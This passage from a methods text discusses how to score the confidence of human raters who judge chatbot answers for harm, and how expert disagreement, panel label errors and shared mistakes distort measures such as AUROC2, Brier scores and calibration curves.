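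Keeping a record of missing labels also shows where they cluster. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built a program that labels pairs of chatbot answers by fixed rules. If the rules don't cover one of the answers, or if both get equally good verdicts, the program leaves the pair unlabeled and records the exclusion. In a separate check on 200 user prompts, the language model that supplies the program's inputs failed to produce usable output for eight, all of them harmful requests about self-harm. Those gaps came from a model's failures rather than expert disagreement, but they show that a few missing items can be concentrated in one dangerous category.

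Before seeing the votes, the auditor should decide how large a split cancels a label. Under the RAND/UCLA manual's nine-member rule, a 6–3 split between the two ends of the scale would make the result "uncertain".

### Scoring against the panel's votes

The auditor can also keep all nine votes and score the rater against each one. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training AI systems this way because, when experts persistently disagree, the concept itself is often ambiguous, and the spread of their labels describes the item better than any single label. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) applies a similar idea to cyberbullying by measuring how far a system's severity predictions are from the spread of the annotators' labels.

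The choice matters a lot for the reply with the crisis number. Both raters call that reply harmful, one with 95% confidence and the other with 65%. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better).

| | 95% sure | 65% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Against the majority label | 0.0025 | 0.12 |
| Averaged over the nine votes | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Against the majority label, the confident rater's score is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025. Against each psychiatrist's label separately, the score is still 0.0025 for the six who said "harmful", but it is 0.95² = 0.9025 for the three who said "harmless". The average is (6 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025)/9, or 0.30. The same calculation gives the cautious rater 0.22, so the cautious rater, who scored worse against the majority label, now scores better.

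The averaged score can also be written as:

share × (1 − share) + (confidence − share)²

Here "share" is the proportion of the panel that agrees with the rater, which is 6/9. The first part is 0.22 whatever confidence the rater states, so nobody can score better than that on this answer. The second part is zero only if the rater states 67% confidence. Averaging over the votes therefore rewards raters for matching their confidence to the panel's level of agreement.

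The effect on the whole audit is similar.

| Treatment of the 30 split answers | Confident rater: Brier | Cautious rater: Brier | Confident rater: AUROC2 | Cautious rater: AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Majority label | 0.0025 | 0.039 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Nine votes | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

AUROC2 is undefined in the top two rows because neither rater makes an error. When the auditor uses the votes, each split answer counts as two-thirds of a correct judgement and one-third of an incorrect one. The 30 split answers therefore count as 10 errors, and the cautious rater reported low confidence on all of its errors.

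In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain the problem with testing calibration against majority labels. They imagine an ideal system that predicts exactly what share of people will choose each label. Its most likely label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so a standard calibration test marks it as underconfident. To pass, it would have to give the majority label a higher probability than the share of people who choose it.

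They showed this on a set of sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people on whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ideal system's error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. A common correction then cut the model's error to 0.03, making it much better calibrated to the majority. Its predictions of how people would judge improved much less, with the average distance from the real vote shares falling only from 0.26 to 0.22.

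Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that adjusting a system's confidence to fit majority labels can worsen its calibration against the annotators' labels. They created artificial data in which one group of items split annotators 70 to 30. The adjustment reduced calibration error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against the annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The 70% view wins every vote, so a system that learns only the majority label always counts as right on these items, and the adjustment raises its confidence towards 100%.

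Human raters could learn the same lesson if an auditor trains them with feedback from majority labels. The cautious rater would see 65% marked as too low on every split answer and would start saying 95%.

Vote shares are only useful if the auditor can estimate them. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per item and warn that careless annotation can look like real disagreement. Nine votes that split 6–3 are compatible with anything from about 35% to 88% support among similar psychiatrists, so the auditor can't criticise a rater for saying 80% on that reply. The error partly averages out over many answers. Tao and colleagues found that correcting a system's confidence with one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as using the full set of votes. That result depends on a large set of items, and an audit with 100 answers per rater would be much noisier.

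### A vote share is not the chance of being right

The main objection to this method is that it measures how many experts agree with a rater, not whether the rater is right. Tao and colleagues define the "true label" as one drawn at random from the annotators' labels. On that definition, a reply that six of nine annotators label "harmful" has a 67% chance of being harmful, but few people who say they are 67% sure a reply is harmful mean that about two-thirds of annotators would label it that way.

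*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states the condition for treating vote shares as probabilities. For example, answers chosen by 60% of people must be correct 60% of the time. There is no reason to assume this condition holds, but an auditor can check it on questions with known answers.

Suppose the dispute is factual, such as whether the crisis number works where the user lives. If each panellist is right two-thirds of the time and errs independently, and working and non-working numbers are equally common, a 6–3 majority is right 89% of the time, well above its 67% share of the vote. The 95% rater would then get a better average Brier score against the facts than the 65% rater, because 95% is closer to 89%. The 95% rater does better if such majorities are right more than 80% of the time, and the 65% rater if they are right less often.

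The majority can also be wrong. A rater who called the crisis number and found it disconnected would be right to be 95% sure that it doesn't work, even if six psychiatrists assumed that it did. Scoring that rater against the votes would penalize them for having good evidence. For factual disputes, the auditor should find out the answer, or record "no label" if that isn't possible.

If the dispute is about how much a direct question about suicide matters, there may be no further fact that makes the majority right. The vote share then measures how widely psychiatrists hold a view. That is useful to know, but a rater asked "How sure are you that this reply is harmful?" reports their own confidence instead. A rater could be certain of the answer while knowing that a third of psychiatrists would disagree.

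The fairest solution is to ask raters for their own verdict and confidence, and then for an estimate of how many of nine psychiatrists would call the reply harmful. The auditor can score the estimate against the votes, but this score doesn't measure whether the rater's verdict is correct. The confident rater might answer "95% sure" and "six of nine", and would then get full credit for knowing that the case is contested.

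### Scoring under each framework

When experts disagree because they apply different standards, the auditor can score the rater once under each standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* recommends that experts state their clinical framework before they start, so that every rating is recorded with the framework behind it. The auditor then has a safety-first label, an engagement label and a cultural-context label for the same answer.

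In the audit of 100 answers, suppose the three dissenters share one framework and the other six experts share another. Under the majority's framework, neither rater makes an error, so AUROC2 is undefined. Under the minority's framework, both raters are wrong on the 30 split answers. The confident rater's AUROC2 is then 0.50, because that rater was 95% sure of all 100 answers. The cautious rater's is 1, because that rater was less sure of every split answer than of any other. The cautious rater's lower confidence therefore identifies the verdicts that a psychiatrist who uses the minority's framework would reject.

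Each framework needs several panellists. With only one psychiatrist per framework, the auditor might mistake that person's habits for the framework's philosophy. With three or more, the auditor can check whether people who declare the same framework agree with each other more than with everyone else. If kappa is 0.7 within frameworks and 0.3 between them, the frameworks explain much of the dispute. If it is 0.3 in both cases, they explain little, and scoring each framework separately would only divide the panel into smaller, less reliable groups.

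The auditor must also choose the frameworks in advance and report every score. Picking each rater's best score afterwards would make uninformative confidence look useful. If three sets of labels were unrelated to each other and to the rater's confidence, with 30 errors in 100 under each, the best of the three AUROC2 scores would average about 0.55 instead of 0.50. Asking raters to declare their framework before they begin avoids this problem, because the auditor then knows which score uses the standard each rater was trying to apply.

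Even when experts disagree, a single score sometimes suits the tool's purpose. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* suggests giving more weight to experts whose philosophy fits a tool with a known use, such as a crisis line. An audit of that tool's raters could do the same. There is no obvious choice of which experts to favor for a general-purpose chatbot, because its next user may be in crisis or only curious.

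For some frameworks, the available answers get ratings too similar to test a rater's confidence. The culturally focused psychiatrist gave 332 of 360 answers the same rating for boundaries, so a rater who gave every answer that rating would match on almost all of them without distinguishing between them. At most 28 answers could show whether that rater's confidence was informative. Before scoring raters under this framework, the auditor would need to add more answers in which the chatbot clearly says that it is an AI.

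## How far does a mistaken panel label distort the confidence scores?

If a panel wrongly answers a question that has a right answer, such as whether a crisis number works, a rater who got it right looks mistaken. Walter and Irwig write that researchers in medical studies without an error-free measure may be tempted to assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with students. This assumption biases the estimated error rates for everyone else.

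An auditor can calculate the damage to the confidence scores under a simplifying assumption. The panel mislabels a share *e* of the answers, and does so equally often whether the rater was right or wrong, sure or unsure. (Mistakes that raters and panel have in common break this assumption and can push the scores either way.)

### How label errors weaken AUROC2

Suppose the rater in the first section's example was actually right on 70 of the 100 answers and had a true AUROC2 of 0.64. If a panel mislabels 10% of the answers, it marks, on average, 7 of the 70 right judgements as errors and 3 of the 30 wrong ones as correct.

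| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correct | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Scored incorrect | 7 | 27 | 34 |

Only 5% of the judgements scored correct are in the wrong row, compared with 21% of those scored incorrect. For a rater with accuracy *a*, two quantities describe this mixing:

p = a(1 − e)/[a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e]

q = ae/[ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)]

Here p is the chance that a judgement scored correct is truly right, and q is the chance that a judgement scored incorrect is truly right. In the example, p is 63/66, or 0.955, and q is 7/34, or 0.206.

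Label errors mean that some of the pairs behind AUROC2 don't contain one right and one wrong judgement.

| Scored correct, but truly | Scored incorrect, but truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the one scored correct has more confidence (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | p(1 − q) = 75.8% | 0.64 |
| Right | Right | pq = 19.7% | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) = 3.6% | 0.50 |
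| Wrong | Right | (1 − p)q = 0.9% | 0.36 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.61. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry makes the two middle rows zero, and the other two rows combine to give a simple formula:

observed AUROC2 − 0.5 = (p − q) × (true AUROC2 − 0.5)

With 10% label error, p − q is 0.75, so the observed AUROC2 is three-quarters as far from 0.5 as the true value. With 20% label error, p − q is 0.53 and the observed AUROC2 is 0.58. The rater's apparent self-knowledge falls by nearly half, although the rater's judgements and confidence have not changed.

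The formula is a standard result from machine learning. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves it for any score that ranks items in two groups when each group contains some items that belong in the other. This version counts ties as half, so it also covers rating forms with only two confidence levels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for AI models' uncertainty scores.

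### Accurate raters lose the most

The same panel distorts a better rater's score more than a worse rater's. The table shows the observed AUROC2 of two raters who each have a true AUROC2 of 0.64.

| Label error | Rater who is right 70% of the time | Rater who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A rater who is 90% accurate makes 10 errors in 100 judgements. A panel with 10% label error catches 9 of them but also marks 9 of the 90 correct judgements as wrong. Half of the 18 recorded errors are therefore the panel's mistakes, and the rater had no reason to feel less sure about those judgements. With 20% label error, a highly competent rater looks almost unaware of their own mistakes.

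Label error can also put raters in the wrong order. Suppose one rater is 90% accurate with a true AUROC2 of 0.70, and another is 70% accurate with a true AUROC2 of 0.65. The first rater's measured AUROC2 falls to 0.60 against a panel with 10% label error, while the second's falls to 0.61.

In research on AI systems, Santilli and colleagues show that independent label errors leave the expected ranking of uncertainty measures unchanged, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) finds that independent noise affects all methods equally when there is enough data. Both studies compare several measures of uncertainty about the same AI outputs, so p and q are the same for every measure. Human raters, however, make their own judgements and differ in accuracy. An auditor can rely on the unadjusted ranking only if the raters are about equally accurate.

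### What two panels reveal about the error rate

The auditor can't observe *e* directly, but a second panel gives some information about it. If both panels err at rate *e* and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate gives e = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)]/2, provided each panel is right more often than not. The hysterectomy panels' highest agreement, 88%, implies about 6% error, and their lowest, 70%, implies about 18%. For the rater who is right 70% of the time, 6% error would reduce a true AUROC2 of 0.64 to 0.62, and 18% error would reduce it to 0.58.

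The panels may not be equally accurate. Agreement of 88% could also mean that one panel is always right and the other is wrong 12% of the time. Either way, when a label has only two options, one panel must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. That is at least 6% for the first pair and 15% for the second.

Agreement gives no such upper limit, because panels also agree when they make the same mistake. If the two panels in the first pair shared a misconception that made both wrong on 5 of every 100 answers, and otherwise erred independently, 88% agreement would imply an error rate of about 11%. The auditor should therefore treat the 6% as a minimum. The 6% is also imprecise if it comes from few answers. If the panels agreed on 88 of 100, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 80% to 93%, and the implied error rate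 from about 4% to 11%.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses the kappa between experts who interpret the same results to correct a medical test's estimated accuracy, and recommends collecting several interpretations for this purpose. Without the correction, the test looks less accurate than it is.

### Undoing the distortion

An auditor with an estimate of *e* can invert the formula to correct the observed AUROC2. The rater's observed accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)a, so the true accuracy, a, is (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). The auditor uses a to calculate p and q, then divides the observed AUROC2's distance from 0.5 by p − q to get the corrected distance. The table shows this correction for a rater who matches the panel on 70% of answers and has an observed AUROC2 of 0.64.

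| Assumed label error | Implied true accuracy | Implied true AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.64 |
| 6% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.70 |
| 18% | 81% | 0.81 |

The corrected score depends heavily on an error rate that the auditor knows only roughly, and the correction also magnifies chance variation. With 100 ratings, the 95% interval around the observed 0.64 runs from about 0.54 to 0.75. Correcting for 10% label error widens it to roughly 0.56 to 0.84, even if the auditor knows the error rate exactly. It is therefore better to report the uncorrected score alongside corrected scores for a range of plausible error rates than to report only one corrected score.

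Similar corrections exist for diagnostic tests. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three that use simple algebra. All three require the reference's error rates to be known and its errors to be independent of the test's.

In discrepancy analysis, a third judge reviews only the answers on which the rater and the panel disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. In the example with 10% label error, a perfect third judge would review the 34 mismatches and restore the 7 judgements that the panel wrongly marked as errors, but would not see the 3 wrong judgements that the panel had accepted. The rater's measured accuracy would be 73% instead of the true 70%, because every correction goes in the rater's favour. AUROC2 would return almost to its true value,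 but only because the third judge is assumed to make no mistakes.

### Calibration curves and meta-d'

A calibration curve plots a rater's actual accuracy at each level of stated confidence. Label error pulls every point towards 50%. At each level:

observed accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The table shows what happens to a perfectly calibrated rater.

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Observed with 10% label error | Observed with 20% label error |
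|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 55% | 54% | 53% |

When some panel labels are wrong, a well-calibrated rater appears overconfident, especially on the judgements they feel surest about. A rater who reports 74% confidence but is right 80% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated against a panel with 10% label error. If the auditor trained raters on that panel's labels, the raters would learn to understate their confidence.

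Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, studied the same problem in AI predictions, using real datasets and simulated annotators who made mistakes at set rates. On income data, the average calibration error started at 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting the predictions to fit the noisy labels raised it to between 9.2 and 12.3 points, depending on the method. Adjusting them to fit labels corrected for the estimated error rates lowered it to between 0.8 and 3.0 points. But on another of the four datasets, one of the three corrected methods made calibration worse.

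Adding more answers to the audit won't remove the bias, because the panel will mislabel the same share of the new ones. A larger panel can reduce it. If three panellists each err independently on 20% of answers, their majority is wrong on about 10%. In some of Hanada and Futami's simulations, a majority vote of three fairly accurate annotators did almost as well as the full correction.

Label error lowers meta-d' and d', because both depend on the reference label. The table continues the first section's example, in which half the answers are harmful.

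| Label error | d' | Meta-d' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.13 |

A 20% label error rate lowers meta-d' by 45% but the ratio meta-d'/d' by only about 6%. This favours the ratio, although it doesn't fix the poor repeatability that Rahnev found. The ratio is less robust for raters who rarely report high confidence. If an ideal rater with the same d' reserved high confidence for their surest 29% of judgements, 10% label error would lower their ratio from 1 to about 0.91.

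### Keeping only the answers on which panels agree

An auditor can reduce label error by scoring raters only on answers that two panels label the same way, or that one panel labels unanimously. But this leaves mostly clear-cut answers, so a rater's scores can change even when every label is correct.

The next table scales the example up to 200 ratings in the same proportions, with no label errors. Half the ratings are on clear answers and half on borderline ones.

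| | High confidence | Low confidence | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answers | 81 of 90 right | 9 of 10 right | 0.50 |
| Borderline answers | 15 of 30 right | 35 of 70 right | 0.50 |
| All answers | 96 of 120 right | 44 of 80 right | 0.64 |

This rater is less confident about borderline answers than clear ones, which is useful because a developer could send the low-confidence ratings for review. But within either type, its confidence is no higher for right judgements than for wrong ones. An auditor who keeps only the clear answers will therefore get an AUROC2 of 0.50, even with perfectly accurate labels, and conclude that the rater's confidence is worthless.

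Scoring only the clear answers also changes calibration. If the rater says 80% for high confidence and 55% for low, the rater is perfectly calibrated on the full set but appears underconfident on the clear answers, where the rater is right 90% of the time at both levels.

Selection can also raise AUROC2, as it would for a rater who notices careless slips on clear answers but misjudges borderline ones with great confidence. The remaining labels can still be wrong. If two panels each err independently on 30% of borderline answers, they agree on 58% of them, and about 16% of those agreed labels are wrong.

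The example also shows that using one error rate for every answer can distort the correction. Suppose the panel mislabels 2% of the clear answers and 30% of the borderline ones, or 16% overall. The rater's observed AUROC2 is then 0.635, hardly lower than the true 0.643, because the rater was only guessing on the borderline answers and would match the label about half the time whether or not the label was right. An auditor who applied the correction with *e* = 16% would overcorrect to about 0.75. The auditor can avoid this by having two panels label a sample of each type and estimating the error rate separately for clear and borderline answers.

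### Estimating error rates without correct labels

Latent-class models estimate how often each judge errs when nobody knows the right answers. They treat the true label as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best explain the judges' pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a method for errors in patient records. Applied to a panel that labels chatbot answers, it works as follows:

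1. The auditor starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote.
2. The program uses them to estimate how common harmful answers are, and how often each panellist misses a harmful answer or flags a harmless one.
3. It uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is harmful.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose half of the answers are harmful and the model estimates error rates of 5%, 20% and 20% for three panellists. The most accurate one calls an answer harmless and the other two call it harmful. If the answer is harmful, the chance of these votes is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.032. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.038. The model therefore gives a 46% probability of "harmful", slightly favouring the most accurate panellist's label over the majority's.

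The method generally needs at least three judges. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two are enough if they judge two populations where the condition is not equally common. Each population provides three independent figures: how often both judges find the condition, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. Two populations provide six figures, which matches the six unknowns (two error rates for each judge and the condition's prevalence in each population).

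Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from an American school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of people tested in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Laboratory cultures gave similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, although those figures came from the same publication as the sanatorium data.

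An auditor could replace the two populations with ordinary conversations and conversations in which users try to provoke harmful answers, and have two panels label both sets. But the method assumes that each panel's error rates are the same in both sets, which is doubtful if the provoked answers are harder to judge.

All these estimates assume that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Panellists who trained in the same profession and read the same guidelines are more likely to make the same mistakes, as two X-rays would be. If two of three panels share a mistaken belief, the model will probably give the third panel the highest error rate.

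Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, points out that a majority vote always produces plausible accuracy figures, even when the assumption of independent errors is false. A method that solves for the error rates algebraically can return impossible ones, which alerts the auditor to the problem. For example, suppose one panel agrees with each of two others on 80% of answers, and those two agree with each other on 62%. If each panel erred independently and equally often on harmful and harmless answers, the first panel's error rate would have to be −11%, so at least one of those assumptions is false. Smaller correlations can still go unnoticed, and Corrada-Emmanuel found that even these are hard to handle.

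Accuracy estimates made from unlabelled data can still be close in practice. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) reports estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real-world datasets. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts the paper's general equations for agreement but disputes its solution for independent judges.

Adding shared errors to the model gives it more unknowns than three judges' votes can determine. Three judges choosing between two labels can vote in eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent figures. The full model in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* has 13 unknowns: one prevalence, six error rates and six terms for errors that pairs of tests share. Researchers therefore have to fix some of these by assumption, and according to an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical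 Tests and Biomarkers*, different assumptions about shared errors can produce inconsistent estimates of accuracy.

For value-laden answers, the hidden label may not represent the truth. If six panellists put safety first and three put engagement first, a latent-class model will probably find a consistent pattern in the six's votes and assign high error rates to the other three. An auditor could test those error rates on answers with a checkable fact, such as whether a crisis number works. If the three do as well as the six on these answers, their high estimated error rates probably reflect a different standard of harm, and the auditor shouldn't use those rates to correct anyone's confidence score.

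## What if raters and panel share the same mistakes?

The correction for label error in the last section assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent of the rater's. But people who have heard the same myths tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot tells a bystander to put a spoon between the teeth of someone having a seizure. First-aid guidance warns against putting anything in the person's mouth, but many people believe the spoon stops the person from swallowing their tongue. If the rater and the panellists all believe this, the rater calls the answer harmless, the panel agrees, and the audit counts the rater's judgement as correct.

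### How a shared mistake raises the score

The rater in the first section's example made 30 errors in 100 ratings, 12 with high confidence and 18 with low. Suppose the panel makes the same mistake on 10 of the 12 confident errors and labels everything else correctly. The auditor then sees this table:

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 58 | 22 | 80 |
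| Does not match | 2 | 18 | 20 |

AUROC2 rises from 0.64 to (1 + 58/80 − 2/20)/2, or 0.81. Calibration seems to improve too. A rater who says "95%" when confident is correct on 80% of those ratings but matches the panel on 97% of them, so comparison with the panel hides the overconfidence.

Using meta-d' does not correct for shared mistakes. If five of the shared errors are harmless answers that the rater called harmful and five are the reverse, d' rises from 1.05 to 1.68 and meta-d' from 1.26 to about 2.9. The ratio of meta-d' to d' rises from 1.2 to 1.7, although an independent label error rate of 20% barely changed it.

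Shared mistakes inflate AUROC2 when the rater felt sure about most of them. If the panel shared 10 of the 18 unsure errors instead, the rater would match the panel on 80% of ratings at both confidence levels, and AUROC2 would fall to 0.50. If the panel shared a third of the errors at each level, AUROC2 would hardly change.

An observed AUROC2 of 0.64 could therefore mean very different things:

| What the panel did | Rater's true AUROC2 |
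|---|---|
| Labelled every answer correctly | 0.64 |
| Mislabelled 10% of answers, independently of the rater | 0.70 |
| Shared 15 of the rater's confident errors and was otherwise right | 0.50 |

In the last row, the rater is right 55% of the time whether confident or not. The auditor can't tell from the raw score which row applies, and a second panel with the same misconceptions would agree with the first. Correcting for independent error can also inflate the score further. Correcting the already inflated score of 0.81 for 5% label error gives 0.90, and correcting it for 10% gives 1.07, which is impossible.

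### Koriat's reversal

The best evidence on whether widely shared errors are likely to be confident ones comes from Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa. It began with a puzzling result in 1975, when he asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages such as Yoruba with their English translations. They guessed right 58% of the time, and were right more often when they felt surer (66% at the highest rating, 54% at the lowest), although they had never heard of some of the languages.

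In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat suspected that people were surer of the answers that most people found appealing, which were usually also the correct ones. To separate appeal from correctness, he needed questions that most people get wrong, so he deliberately included misleading ones. He gave 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. The students picked an answer and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. At least 28 students chose the correct answer on 35 questions, and at least 28 chose the wrong one on 13.

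In *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), Koriat repeated the test with pictures. One group judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and another judged which of two shapes covered more area, with 40 pairs in each task.

The studies report gamma, which is closely related to AUROC2. Among all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, excluding ties in confidence, gamma is the share in which the correct answer had more confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer did. Zero means confidence carries no information about correctness, and a negative value means the person was typically more confident when wrong. The rater with an AUROC2 of 0.64 has a gamma of 0.53.

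| Task | Gamma where most people were right | Gamma where most people were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.47 (35 items) | −0.24 (13 items) |
| Longer line | 0.32 (32 items) | −0.25 (8 items) |
| Larger shape | 0.30 (21 items) | −0.34 (15 items) |

On the 57 general-knowledge questions without a clear majority, gamma was 0.04. Koriat calls this pattern the consensuality principle, meaning that confidence follows the share of people who give an answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

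The reversal also appeared in a third experiment, where 26 students could bet up to 10 shekels on each judgement about shapes. On pairs that had misled most people in the earlier experiment, they bet more on their wrong choices than on their right ones. So paying raters for well-placed confidence probably won't solve the problem either.

"Rather than correctness" slightly overstates the general-knowledge result. Koriat compared the 13 misleading questions with 13 others on which a majority of about the same size was right. Confidence was higher for the majority answer by 4.8 percentage points on the misleading questions and by 15.8 on the others. Popularity alone can't explain that difference. Some of the few students who didn't choose a misleading answer may have known the right one and been justifiably sure of it.

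The shapes experiment also shows that a consensus label can make overconfident raters look underconfident. On 36 of the pairs, students' mean confidence was 73% but they were right only 57% of the time, so they were overconfident by 16 percentage points. They agreed with the majority's choice 78% of the time, so an auditor who used that choice as the reference would have called them underconfident by 5 points.

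These figures come from lists that Koriat loaded with misleading items, so they don't show how often shared errors occur in ordinary work. An audit of chatbot answers might contain very few. But the studies suggest that when most people share an error, they also tend to feel sure about it, and that combination inflates AUROC2.

### The self-consistency model

Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), explains how confidence could follow popularity even if people know nothing about each other's answers. In a simple version, a person choosing between two options does the following:

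1. They call to mind one consideration, such as a fact, an association or a way of reading the question. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations.
2. They notice which option it favours.
3. They repeat this a few times, stopping at a limit of, say, seven considerations, or earlier if several in a row favour the same option.
4. They choose the option that most of the considerations favoured.
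5. They base their confidence on how consistently the considerations favoured it.

Suppose three-quarters of what people can recall about seizures suggests that the spoon is harmless, because they have seen it in films and heard about swallowed tongues. If each person draws exactly seven considerations at random, 93% will call the answer harmless. About 48% of that group will have six or seven considerations on their side and feel very sure. Among the 7% who call it harmful, only about 2% will have a sample that one-sided. The popular answer gets more confidence even though it is wrong, because confidence here depends only on how one-sided each person's sample is.

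In this model, a person's confidence is their estimate of whether they would choose the same answer again. People treat that consistency as a sign of being right, which works on most questions because the considerations that come to mind usually favor the correct answer.

Repeated testing supports the idea. When students judged the same shapes five times, they were more confident when they gave their usual answer (74%) than when they gave a different one (67%). They were also more confident in quick answers, so they may have used speed partly as a cue, and Koriat accepts that several mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Whichever mechanism is responsible, asking panellists to label an answer twice would make a shared mistake look dependable, because students repeated their wrong answers more often than their right ones on the misleading general-knowledge questions.

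### Confidence in attitudes and preferences

Many of the judgements in a harm audit, unlike quiz questions, have no answer key that can expose a popular mistake. Koriat's group has studied judgements of this kind too. Koriat et al. (2015) review experiments in which people agreed or disagreed with beliefs such as "powerful people tend to exploit others", took sides on issues such as capital punishment, and chose between options such as adopting a dog or a cat. Participants didn't see anyone else's responses.

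Participants were more confident when they gave the majority answer. After adjusting for differences between people and experiments, mean confidence was 76.6 for majority answers and 73.5 for minority answers. The gap was nearly the same in four tasks with little social content, such as comparing lines, where the figures were 76.3 and 73.4. Across the tasks, the gap grew with the size of the majority.

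People may sense which opinions are popular and feel safer holding them. The similar gap for lines and shapes counts against this explanation, because people have little reason to conform about the length of a line. Social influence could still have some effect on attitudes, where participants could often guess the common view.

If an auditor collected a hundred such preferences from each person, treated the majority's choice as correct, and computed AUROC2, most people would probably score above 0.5. That would usually be taken to mean that they know when they are right, but whether to adopt a dog is a preference with no correct answer. Raters' confidence in their judgments of the letter to the mother could likewise follow a panel's verdict without showing that they know when they are right.

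The gap is small on average, so a very high AUROC2 on value-laden answers would need further explanation. For beliefs, attitudes and preferences, Koriat et al. report that confidence depended more on how consistently a person gave the same answer than on how many others gave it. A rater with settled but unusual values may therefore be very sure of minority verdicts. Scoring against a consensus label would count those verdicts as confident errors, lowering that rater's score and raising the scores of colleagues with more common values.

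Popular moral verdicts may be mostly right, as popular answers to ordinary quiz questions are. If so, raters who are more confident in popular verdicts would also tend to be more confident in right ones. But an audit can't establish that popular verdicts are mostly right when the panel's verdict is its only evidence of what is right.

### Six annotators and 150 customer-service conversations

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, September 2026) has nearly all the data needed to test for shared mistakes in ratings of AI systems. Chang, Mao and Qi built pairs of conversations between a simulated customer and an AI agent. They told the agent to be friendlier, clearer or better at solving the customer's problem in one conversation than in the other. The conversation with the better instructions counted as the correct choice, so the reference label didn't come from a panel.

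Six annotators from the researchers' own company checked 150 pairs, with three people judging each. They chose the better conversation and rated their confidence as 0 (a guess), 1 (leaning) or 2 (certain). The paper's tables compare that confidence with agreement between annotators:

| Comparison | More confident | Less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, all three certain (41 pairs) or not (109 pairs) | 0.545 | 0.270 |
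| Agreement between two annotators, both certain or not | 78% | 61% |

The second row pools the paper's counts for every two annotators who judged the same pairs. In both rows, sure annotators agreed more, as the consensuality principle predicts. The rows don't show whether these annotators were also more often correct, because no table compares confidence with the constructed label.

One comparison comes closer to testing this. An AI judge removed the 36 pairs on which its own choice contradicted the constructed label, leaving 114. The annotators' majority matched the label on 84% of the remaining pairs and 39% of the removed ones, but the annotators' mean confidence was 1.49 in both groups.

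That could be confident shared error, but the label may be wrong instead. An agent can ignore an instruction to be clearer, in which case the conversation labeled "better" is no better. A wrong label is quite likely, since the AI judge and the human majority both rejected the label on 22 of the removed pairs. The averages also cover all the choices in a group, so we can't tell from them whether individual annotators were more confident when they were right.

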